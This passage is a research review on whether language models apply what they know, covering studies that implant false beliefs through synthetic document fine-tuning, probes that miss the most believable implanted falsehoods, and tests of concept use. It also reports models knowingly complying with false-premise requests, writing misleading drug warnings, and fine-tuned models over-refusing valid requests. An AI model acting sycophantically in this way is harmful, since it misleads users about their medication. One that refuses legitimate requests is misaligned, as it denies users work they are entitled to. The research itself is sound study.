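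Updating the weights by fine-tuning or editing led to very few such inferences, and helped only when the definition and the expected inference shared words. Putting the definition in the context helped on every type of test. Liu and colleagues later found the same difference between answers that repeat words from the edit and answers that don't.

A model that learns "a dravel is a pump with no moving parts" in this way might therefore reject the claim that a dravel has moving parts, which uses the same words, but accept a claim about its impeller, even though an impeller is a moving part. However, the models tested were small and older, and each update used very little text.

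### Training on documents about 24 false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used far more text in *Believe It or Not*. They used 24 false claims, in four classes of plausibility, to test whether a model can come to treat a false claim the way it treats ordinary knowledge.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
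| Event before the training cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution. |
| Event after the training cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariffs within days and never imposed them. |

Egregious claims contradict basic science, history or common knowledge. Subtle ones are technical and sound plausible. The model may have learned the truth about the earlier events, but its training data can't contradict claims about the later ones. (The published list of false claims includes the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota legislators, which really happened, so it may not always give the version that the researchers used.)

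For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. The added detail settled some of the questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether an inverse-cube law would change the length of the year. They then used three methods to implant the claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time.

The first was prompting. Another model, Claude, wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before the conversation, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, for which they broke the description into single-sentence edits. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on many generated documents that all treat the claim as true. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The generated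 documents for a single claim total about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to produce.

### Indirect questions and practical tasks

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the models applied the claims in tasks that didn't ask about them. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

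The prompted models and the document-trained models mostly gave answers that fitted the false claims, except for the egregious claims in the practical tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly on all three kinds of test. One subtle claim was that an invented psychological effect draws financial traders to prices that match Fibonacci ratios. When the researchers asked whether a finance degree should include psychology, the document-trained model recommended it and cited the invented effect. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave the usual arguments for each side and never mentioned the effect.

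Writing oven code has little in common with reading articles about cakes, so this is a large change of format. The variety of the training documents seems to have made the transfer possible. Slocum and colleagues compared training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description with training on 40,000 documents of many kinds. The models did about equally well on direct questions, but those trained on the varied documents did much better on indirect ones. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that varied wording helped their models answer questions at all. Here it was enough for direct questions, but using the claim elsewhere took documents with different purposes.

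Models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, as often as they did to questions in English.

### Challenging the false claims

Slocum and colleagues then gave the models reasons to doubt the claims. In one set of instructions, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted models often went back to giving true answers, while the document-trained models changed little, except on some of the egregious claims.

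In the Kansas example, voters actually rejected the amendment. After the warning, the prompted model answered correctly, while the document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. In another test, the researchers told the model that its earlier answer came from a different model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with it. The document-trained model questioned a side issue, whether a court was still blocking the resulting abortion ban, but again answered that the amendment had passed.

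When a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions, the document-trained models also mostly kept to their claims and sometimes defended them with details from the training documents.

More reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason in writing, and let it write up to 1,200 tokens before answering. It switched between the true and false versions partway through at most 10% of the time. In one answer, it noted the common and correct advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on the false figure of 450°F.

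Evidence in the context worked better than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed true account, the document-trained models accepted the implanted claims much less often. But the original model also accepted detailed false accounts from the search, even when they contradicted facts the model had learned. So the improvement probably came from a general tendency to follow search results, with little checking against stored knowledge.

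### The model with the wrong law of gravity

Under Newton's law, two masses attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The implanted version replaced r² with r³ and included the false claim that Newton had published the law in this form. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter under the real law and an eighth under the false one.

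After training on the documents, the model used the false inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. The law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

So the training had not erased what the model needed to reject the law. It had probably left intact a great deal of physics and astronomy that contradicts an inverse-cube law. Jupiter, for instance, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Under the real law, the period of a circular orbit of radius r grows with r¹·⁵, which gives Jupiter a year of about 12 Earth years, as astronomers observe. Under the false law, the period would grow with r², giving Jupiter a year of about 27 Earth years. The model may have used a check like this, or it may have recalled the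 correct formula, which it must have learned from many texts.

A physics problem gives the masses and the distance, and the model has to supply the formula. The problem doesn't prompt the model to check the formula, so the model can use the version from its latest training. A request for criticism shows the model the formula and tells it to look for a conflict, which changes the task from recall to recognition. The failure on the physics problem seems to occur at the first of the three steps of recalling, noticing and saying, although the criticism shows that the right law was still available to the model.

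A tester who asks only direct questions can therefore underestimate what a model has stored. If the model gives wrong instructions for a dravel and then defines it wrongly, the tester might conclude that it never learned the right definition. But the model could still retrieve that definition when asked to find the mistake in a text. Kim and colleagues found that rewording a question sometimes recovers a fact that the model seemed to lack, and changing the task can apparently do the same.

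The egregious claims were easier to catch, and conflict with older knowledge explains this better than the possibility that the model picked whichever claim stood out most. It may have picked that way because the researchers told it that the text contained false beliefs, so it had to name something. The generated documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and asking the models about their surprising beliefs often brought up the implanted claim. But that should have made the plausible claims stand out too, and the document-trained models usually failed to find the error in those.

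The gravity result suggests that asking a model to look for mistakes can help it use what it has learned, but it is not evidence that the model would detect the mistake unprompted, as it would have to in a service log.

### How earlier knowledge resists a false claim

Other tests also suggest that resistance depends on how strongly a claim conflicts with earlier training. In one, the model read two full accounts, one based on the truth and one on the false claim, and judged which was more likely to be true. When the claim was egregious, neither prompting nor document training was very effective at making the model choose the false account.

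Slocum and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which false claims training would instill. Before training, they measured the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in results on most of their tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the results less well, apparently because they reflected its stored knowledge less accurately than the probabilities did.

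The less plausible claims also needed more varied training documents. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly mark sections of code with a comment telling reviewers to ignore them. When the researchers kept the amount of training the same but used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000, the share of answers that accepted this claim fell from 80% to 50%. Acceptance of more plausible claims remained high with the smaller set.

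A model would probably learn a false claim about a rare technical term easily during training. Few texts mention dravels, an obscure type of pump, so the model has few other facts to contradict a manual that describes them wrongly. By contrast, the model could find the error in a law of gravity because it had learned the relevant physics from textbooks.

Labelling the documents as false did surprisingly little. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and that its purpose was to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a list of the specific errors. Both notices weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when the researchers asked the models whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they weren't. A model can thus identify a document as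 false when a question asks about it, and still learn the document's claims when it trains on the text. (Making the people and institutions in the documents more or less credible made no difference either, in contrast to the experiments on source reliability that used random tags.)

One treatment did prevent the models from adopting any of the claims. The researchers trained them on generated conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation with an instruction saying that the claim was false and that the model must pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction for the test, the models answered truthfully. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the training changed only how the models play a role. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents was less effective.

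### What probes found inside the models

A model could repeat a false claim while its internal activity still marked the claim as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements about ordinary facts, then applied it to the implanted claims.

For most claims outside the egregious class, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false, in both the document-trained and the prompted models. But the prompted models often abandoned the same claims under pressure, so the probe's result poorly predicted how firmly a model would hold a claim. The probe may have detected what the model was treating as true at that moment.

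The researchers gave a second probe a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 ordinary facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained the probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. They included the implanted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising generated text.

This probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all five about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about events before it. In these cases, no single direction in the model's activity reliably separated the false claim from real knowledge. A system that relied on such a probe to catch implanted falsehoods would miss the most believable ones.

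A successful detection also doesn't prove that the model represents a claim as false. Slocum and colleagues analysed a similar probe and found that it relied partly on signs of falsehood, but also on signs that a text was hypothetical or described something unusual. The generated documents tended to present their claims as surprising, which may have left a separate trace in the model.

### What edited facts can show about ordinary knowledge

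An edited fact has to compete with an older one, while a model that learns the definition of a new word usually has nothing to replace. This competition makes a missing ripple effect hard to interpret. A model that still names Jill Biden as first lady after an edit may have failed to infer the new answer, or it may have recalled an old sentence about her that the edit did not affect.

The second possibility complicates tests of definitions, because a model that has learned separately that dravels need no oil can reject a claim about oiling one without using the definition. Its answer would be right but wouldn't show that the model could reject a less familiar claim that the same definition rules out. Editing the definition and asking about oil again could help distinguish the two possibilities, because an answer that depends on the definition should change.

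However, AlphaEdit's poor results are weak evidence about normal learning. The method calculates a change to a few layers that makes a particular word more likely after a particular name. Ordinary training uses many different sentences and can change every layer. Feng and colleagues found that the layers that store a fact affect which inferences a model can make from it. An edited model may therefore fail to make inferences from a fact because of where AlphaEdit stored it, even if the model could have made them after learning the fact normally.

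Training on synthetic documents is closer to normal training, because the model learns to predict ordinary-looking text. But 40,000 documents about one claim is far more than are written about most technical terms. Models typically began to treat the false claims as true after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A new word might need fewer, since the model hasn't already learned a different definition. These results show that a fact learned only from documents can affect code, estimates and advice, but not that a definition in one manual would do so.

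Competition from older facts can't explain every failure. Adam Jacobson had no previous birthplace, and the new things Onoe and colleagues defined had no previous definitions. The models in those experiments were small, but they too could often repeat what they had learned without using it to answer a question that required more than repetition.

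## Testing released models on defining a concept and applying it

Invented words and edited facts let researchers control what a model has learned, but most people ask released models about real concepts. Training data usually includes many definitions, discussions and examples of such a concept, so models should be able to use it more easily in a new format. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that seven well-known models could nearly always define a concept but often failed to recognise, produce or correct an example of it. Part of this gap comes from how they measured it, and the models are now old. Studies from 2026 find large gaps on some tasks and none on others.

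### Questions that only someone who understands can answer

A teacher can't ask a student about every possible poem. A few questions are enough, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways, such as thinking that the lines have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. Mancoridis and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. An interpretation of a concept is a function, f, that assigns 1 to every text that counts as valid and 0 to every other text. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and F is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, that only the correct human interpretation can pass:

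If f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways: correctly, as a poem with a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, or as any poem with three lines. Two questions then form a keystone. Asking whether a real haiku is a haiku identifies the people who expect 5-8-5, and asking the same about a three-line poem with four syllables per line identifies those who accept any three lines.

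A model might interpret a concept in a way that no person would, for example by treating a 5-7-5 poem as a haiku unless it mentions the sea. It could answer both questions correctly and still misjudge many poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages, and call each question the model then gets wrong a potemkin. On this account, an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

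In the main experiment, the keystone is a definition. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what a haiku is.

### Thirty-two concepts and four tasks

The concepts included 12 literary techniques (such as analogy), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters). Each model defined every concept and then used it in three ways. The failure rates for those three tasks cover only concepts the model defined correctly.

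| Task | What the model had to do | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Define the concept | – | 5.8% |
| Classification | Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generation | Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is twice the raw error because a model could get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. A rate of 0 means the model made no errors, and 1 means it did no better than chance. A model that knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random would have to guess on 55% of the questions to get 27.5% wrong. The other two rates don't need this correction because guessing hardly ever produces a valid haiku.

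In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked about the result, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

### Hard items, doubtful labels and the human standard

The published results by domain help separate failures to apply a concept from other causes of error. These results are simple averages over the seven models, with classification results converted to raw error.

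| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Models were worst at classifying examples of psychological biases, where the labels are the most open to dispute. The examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one, a 19-year-old worries because his girlfriend is secretive and guards her phone. The question is whether he shows naive cynicism, the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Three psychologists labelled each post, and the majority vote set the label.

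Suppose each psychologist independently gives the right answer 80% of the time. The majority answer would then be right about 90% of the time, and a fourth, equally skilled psychologist would disagree with it on about 26% of the questions. The models' answers differed from it on 35%, so doubtful labels could account for much of their error in this domain. But those labels can't explain the overall result, because excluding the psychology questions lowers the raw classification error only from 27.5% to about 25%.

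Game theory has clear right answers, and a program checked what the models generated. But the extra conditions were demanding enough that a model could understand a concept and still fail. For example, it might make an arithmetic mistake when writing a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a fixed number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. One listed condition even looks impossible. It requires a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice across both players, but in a symmetric game, players who choose the same action receive the same payoff. This condition could have affected at most seven of the 224 generated answers.

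Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 scored edits, so the 40% for editing mostly reflects that one domain. Some of the literary concepts depend on syllables, stress or rhyme. A model processes tokens, which carry little direct information about sound, so it may fail to write a haiku because it miscounts the syllables.

Another objection is that people also fail to use what they can define. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students memorise definitions for exams without understanding them, and criticises the lack of a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues defend the difficulty of their tasks by citing selected mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they did not give the tasks to people. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models, which is plausible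 for haiku but less so for synesis or weak dominance. The question about Moses also shows that people can fail to use what they know, since they answer it despite knowing that Noah built the ark.

The post also says that doubling inflates the results, and it halves all three columns to undo this. That is a mistake because only the classification rate had been doubled, and the 40% rates for generation and editing are raw.

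Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether defining a concept was too weak a test of understanding it. In a simulation, they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before it passed. This only modestly improved the models' chances of classifying ten more examples correctly, so even a short exam that included examples would have been a poor guide to how these models would do on the next ones.

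### Models grading their own answers

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or it might apply different ideas in different tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues tested for the second possibility by having nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether each text was an example. On average, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason in writing, did so only 1.5% of the time. The published scores are again twice these rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself on about half of its game theory examples, as often as it would have by guessing at random.

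These contradictions are also a problem for the formal definition, which represents a model's understanding as a single function. If a model treats a text as a haiku when writing it but not when judging it, no single function describes both responses.

Another automated procedure starts from questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. When a model answers one correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades the answers, and any grade other than the expected one counts as a failure. The published failure rate was 0.62, which is twice the share of grades that were wrong (31%).

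Mancoridis and colleagues describe this as a lower bound. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and the procedure misses any wrong answer that the model accepts. That argument supports the raw 31% but not the doubled figure, and it doesn't show that the mistake concerns the concept. In their example, Claude correctly answers that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then fails to agree with that answer when grading it. Claude may understand cousins well enough and have miscounted the generations while grading.

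The test also gets harder if a model writes harder questions for itself, which might explain a puzzle from the LessWrong post. The reasoning models rarely contradicted themselves about their own examples, yet o3-mini gave the wrong grade 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

The study is good evidence that models from 2024 and early 2025 did not reliably apply concepts they could define correctly. It is weaker evidence that the models misunderstood concepts in ways no person would, since that claim requires a comparison with people.

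### Stating and applying rules in newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of these tests on models from 2026. The closest test of frontier models is *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), in which models had to infer the rules of an invented physics, rewrite them in a usable form and predict what would happen. In their 45 numerical predictions, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never stated the right physics in words and then computed the wrong numbers.

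The models still failed 9 of the 15 trials. In Claude's two failures, it stated a rule correctly but then dropped or distorted it in the rewriting stage. GPT-5.5 got the content right every time, but its rule set was bloated or badly organised in three of its five trials. Gemini mostly failed to infer the rules. Fifteen trials is a small sample, and the rules were in the context, which models have always found easier to use than rules in their weights. But the result suggests that newer models don't all share the weakness Mancoridis and colleagues found.

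Models can also apply a concept better than they define it. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), models learned a concept from labelled examples in the prompt. Each example had seven or eight attributes, and the concept depended on about three or four of them. The models classified new examples with an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.83, but the concepts they wrote down reached only 0.50 to 0.63. The written versions tended to include nearly every attribute, relevant or not. A model that has learned what dravels are from service records might handle new records well but define the word badly. Testers who screened models by asking for a definition would then reject a model that could apply the concept.

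*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that process images. A model could name a flower species correctly while giving the wrong number of petals. Requiring an explanation generally lowered the accuracy of the labels, with some exceptions. For example, Llama 4 Scout classified textures correctly 86.1% of the time with one structured kind of explanation, up from 76.4% with no explanation. Writing out the relevant facts had helped the small models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies, but those models had learned the facts almost perfectly. A model that writes an incorrect explanation may then reason from false information.

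### Judging members and listing them

The potemkin study used different examples for classification and generation, so the two are hard to compare. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models two tasks with the same list of 15 words and the same rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one task, the model judged whether each word fitted the rule, one word at a time. In the other, it listed all the words that fitted.

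The score for both tasks is F1, which penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions:

F1 = 2 × correct inclusions / (words included + words that belong)

If ten words belong and a model lists six, five of them correctly, its score is 2 × 5 / (6 + 10), or 0.625.

As Qwen2.5 grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, its score for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and its score for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The gap between the two scores shrank from 0.34 to 0.29 but did not close. When Chen and colleagues asked models to write the rule as a short computer program, they scored about 0.99, higher than for judging. This task was easy because the prompt had already stated the rule.

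The format caused part of the difficulty with listing. Letting the models tick items on a list raised their scores by 0.02 to 0.13. Reasoning helped much more, cutting the gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 0.259 to 0.008. This suggests that the model already had the knowledge to list the words and only needed a chance to check them one by one.

Reasoning helped less reliably when models had to write tests for computer programs from a description and examples. Without reasoning, they judged individual programs with scores of 0.74 to 0.90, but their tests accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs because the models invented requirements that weren't in the description. Reasoning narrowed the gap for a Claude Opus model but not for GPT-5.1. A model that writes a checklist for dravel reports might also invent requirements and reject accurate reports.

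Most of the errors in the lists were omissions, which the models were also bad at finding. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists, models detected wrong additions six to seven times as often as missing items. Similarly, a model is probably much less likely to catch a report that misleads by leaving out a failed inspection than one that makes a false claim about an impeller, since the false claim is in the text to check.

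### Recognising a belief and predicting what follows

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel and to use that to understand their behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compares recognising someone's state of mind with using it. Its clearest results come from SimpleToM, a benchmark with three questions about each short story. If Ana picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, for example, the questions might be whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or put it back, and whether it was reasonable for her to pay for it.

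Saxena and colleagues tested three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B recognised the state of mind 99.4% of the time, but it correctly predicted the behaviour only 28.9% of the time and correctly judged it only 26.2%. The gap between its recognition score and its combined score on the two applied tasks was 71.9 points. The smallest gap for any of the models was 21.0 points.

Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model that scored 28.9% systematically preferred the wrong answer, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B got only 3.1% of the judgements right. The most likely explanation is that the models answered from what the story said about the milk, which was more prominent, and ignored what Ana knew, even though they had that information.

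Saxena and colleagues tried several remedies. These are Llama's scores for predicting behaviour:

| Help given to the model | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Brief extra training on an answered question from a related story | 37.1% |
| A reminder of the person's state of mind | 63.2% |
| The answered question as an example in the prompt | 66.0% |
| The reminder and the extra training | 69.7% |

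The reminder accounted for most of the improvement, which fits many earlier results in which models used a fact better when it was in their context than when it was elsewhere. For all three models, the reminder also worked better than the other prompts on this benchmark, including an instruction to reason step by step. But a reminder identifies the fact that matters, and a service log does not. The answered example lowered Llama's score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. Even with the reminder and extra training, Llama answered only 51.7% of all the applied questions correctly, about the same as guessing.

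The gap was much smaller on two other benchmarks. On OpenToM it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points, and on DynToM, Qwen2.5 7B did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. The questions compared on these benchmarks are less closely matched, and scores were low overall, so a small gap may mean only that a model did badly at both tasks. The large gaps show how much a small model's ability to recognize a concept can differ from its ability to use it, but they aren't typical of every test.

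### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. Someone who asserts that it is raining implies that they believe it, and the second half denies that they do. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models, most of them open models of various sizes, understood this.

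Researchers built sentences from 200 statements and asked the models whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say them. Like people, the models generally accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions. Rewording Moore's sentences didn't make them more acceptable, but acceptance rose by 53 points with written reasoning and 40 points without when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then commenting on it. The same change raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. So the models could apply the idea beyond its textbook wording.

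Zheng and colleagues also compared what a model would assert with what it would accept from someone else. Suppose someone has evidence that a gate is closed but believes that it is open. When asked what they themselves could say in that position, the models chose only to deny that the gate was closed. But when asked separately who might say "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that", they included a speaker in that position. Such mismatches were more frequent when the models wrote out their reasoning.

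It isn't obvious which answer is wrong. Some philosophers hold that a person may assert whatever their evidence supports, and on that view Robin could say the sentence. But the two answers follow different standards, so the models were not interpreting another speaker based on what they would say in that speaker's place. Their written reasoning suggests that they recalled the paradox and applied a rule about it. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces.

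A model that does well on Moore's sentences might still miss a less famous kind of inconsistency. Philosophers have discussed the rule behind Moore's sentences for decades, so it is easy to recall. A model that has the definition of a dravel can't draw on a similar literature to decide which reports about dravels to doubt.

### Claims that begin with "I know" or "I believe"

KaBLE, an older benchmark from *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a few words of framing change how a model treats the same claim. Models were asked about true and false statements directly and after introductions such as "I know that". For true claims, average accuracy was 92.1% with "I know" and 85.7% without it, so the phrase seems to make models more likely to answer "yes".

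It is less clear what a model should answer when a speaker says "I know that p" and p is false. Nobody can know something false, so a model that takes the statement at face value should conclude that p is true. Suzgun and colleagues set no right answer for these questions, but a model that is supposed to catch false claims should not trust the speaker's confidence.

Other questions required the model to report a belief, not check it, for example "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is always yes, but when p was false, the models in the 2024 study answered correctly only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the belief belonged to someone else, such as Mary. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who helped lead the research, describes telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains. If he then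 asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth. Here the model does use its stored knowledge unprompted, but the task doesn't call for it.

A later version covered 24 models, and Nature Asia's press release about it, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives separate results for models released from May 2024 onwards. When asked directly, these newer models correctly identified 91.5% of false statements, up from 71.5% for older ones. They were still 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. For beliefs attributed to other people, the gap had shrunk to 1.6%. The models had therefore improved much more at identifying false statements than at separating questions about a user's beliefs from questions about the facts. Models available in late 2026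 are newer and may do better.

### Whether recognition or production is weaker

Models are usually worse at producing answers than at judging them. Chen and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence, because their models judged and listed the same words under the same rule. GPT-4o's failed rhyme, the wrong petal counts and the badly stated concepts in *Beyond Prediction* also support this, as do most of the multiple-choice results after fine-tuning. The potemkin study is inconclusive. Its models made more raw errors in generation than in classification, but the order reverses after the correction for guessing, and the two tasks used different examples.

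Definitions are the main exception. Models produce them easily because training texts contain so many, and in the potemkin study they defined concepts more reliably than they recognised examples. Recognition can also be harder when the cases are ambiguous. Models that wrote acceptable examples of psychological biases about 84% of the time classified only 65% of the Reddit posts correctly, although part of that difference probably comes from the labels.

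Checking a claim about a dravel's impeller is a recognition task, because the model is shown the claim. This should make the task easier if the model treats the claim as something to check. Llama recognised what the people in the stories knew almost every time, but did not use this information when the next question was about something else. A request for help oiling a dravel's impeller similarly doesn't ask whether a dravel has one, and models sometimes comply with such requests even when they can identify the false premise.

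## False claims built into questions and requests

A request can rest on a false claim that the user isn't asking about. For example, "Write the steps for oiling the impeller on my dravel" falsely assumes that a dravel has an impeller. Sycophancy means going along with a user's belief at the expense of accuracy. Its clearest form is when a model recognises the false assumption but writes the steps anyway because the user wants them.

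*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt. This rule excludes cases where the model doesn't know the relevant fact, but not cases where it knows the fact and fails to apply it to the request.

### Warning people off a drug under one of its names

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether models use definitions to reject requests. It used drugs that have exactly one brand name and one generic name, such as Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. In a sample request from Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, the user says that Tylenol has new side effects and asks for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. A model needs only the definition of Tylenol, and no other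 pharmacology, to object to this request.

The researchers picked 50 drugs, ranging from the ten most common names in large collections of training text to names ranked around 400th. They tested three OpenAI models and two of Meta's Llama models, all of which had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly in the group's earlier work. Each model received the request on its own, with permission to refuse, with an instruction to recall how the two names were related, and with both hints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the replies by whether they refused and whether they explained the flaw. It agreed with human reviewers on 98% of a sample of 50.

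These are the numbers of refusals out of 50, where the published text gives them:

| Model | Plain request | Permission to refuse | Both hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 32 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 31 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | – | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | About the same | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | About the same | At least 33 |

The three OpenAI models wrote every misleading letter that the plain request asked for. But the 50 requests shared one template, so the result covers only one kind of letter about 50 drugs, and different wording might have led to more refusals.

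The premise is also a little less absurd than a dravel with an impeller, because a warning about one product could occasionally be right. A brand-name pill can have its own fillers or come from a contaminated batch. But a response based on these differences would at least mention that the active ingredient is the same.

### What the hints reveal

Telling GPT-4 and GPT-4o that they could refuse gave them no information about drugs, yet they then turned down more than 60% of the requests. With both hints, each model refused 47 times and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. The models must therefore have had the relevant fact for nearly all the letters they had been willing to write. Their main obstacle seems to have been saying that the claim was false, rather than recalling the fact or noticing the conflict.

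The results may also depend partly on whether the models noticed the flaw. The version that permitted refusal also hinted at a flaw by encouraging the models to consider whether the request was logical. Adding the recall cue then produced another 15 or 16 refusals, perhaps because the models wouldn't otherwise have thought about how the names were related. In their discussion, Chen, Gao and colleagues say this cue told the models outright that the names were equivalent, which would be a bigger hint than the one described in their methods. A cleaner test would let the model refuse for any reason without hinting that something was wrong.

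The smaller models fit this account less well, as does Llama 3 70B. With both hints, Llama 3 8B refused 33 requests without explaining the flaw, up from one before. It may have refused only because it was given permission, without using what it knew about the drug. GPT-4o mini still wrote 19 of the 50 letters. Llama 3 70B gained nothing from permission alone but refused 46 times when it also had the recall cue. For that model, connecting the fact with the request may have been harder than disagreeing with the user.

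Nobody could use the recall cue routinely, because they would have to know in advance which fact each request contradicts. For example, a user who needs the warning usually doesn't know that Tylenol is acetaminophen.

### Training models to refuse

Chen, Gao and colleagues next tried to make the hints unnecessary. They collected 300 replies that three OpenAI models gave with both hints, covering 50 drug pairs in both directions. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B to give such replies to the request without hints. The Llama training took under an hour, at an estimated cost of less than $10.

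On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and refusals with the right reason rose from 5 to 79. Llama's refusals rose from 30 to 99, and those with the right reason from 0 to 70. The results were similar for singers, for writers and their pseudonyms, and for places with two names.

Examples about drugs can't teach a model which writer used which pseudonym, so when the fine-tuned models correctly explained the flaw in these other subjects, they must have been using facts they already knew. The training changed how they used those facts, which is good evidence that missing knowledge was not the problem.

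But 21 of GPT-4o mini's refusals and 29 of Llama's lacked the right reason, so the models had partly learned to refuse any request that looked like the training examples. The researchers also wrote 20 valid requests, based on ten real drug recalls, five cancelled events and five government announcements. GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 and Llama with 12.

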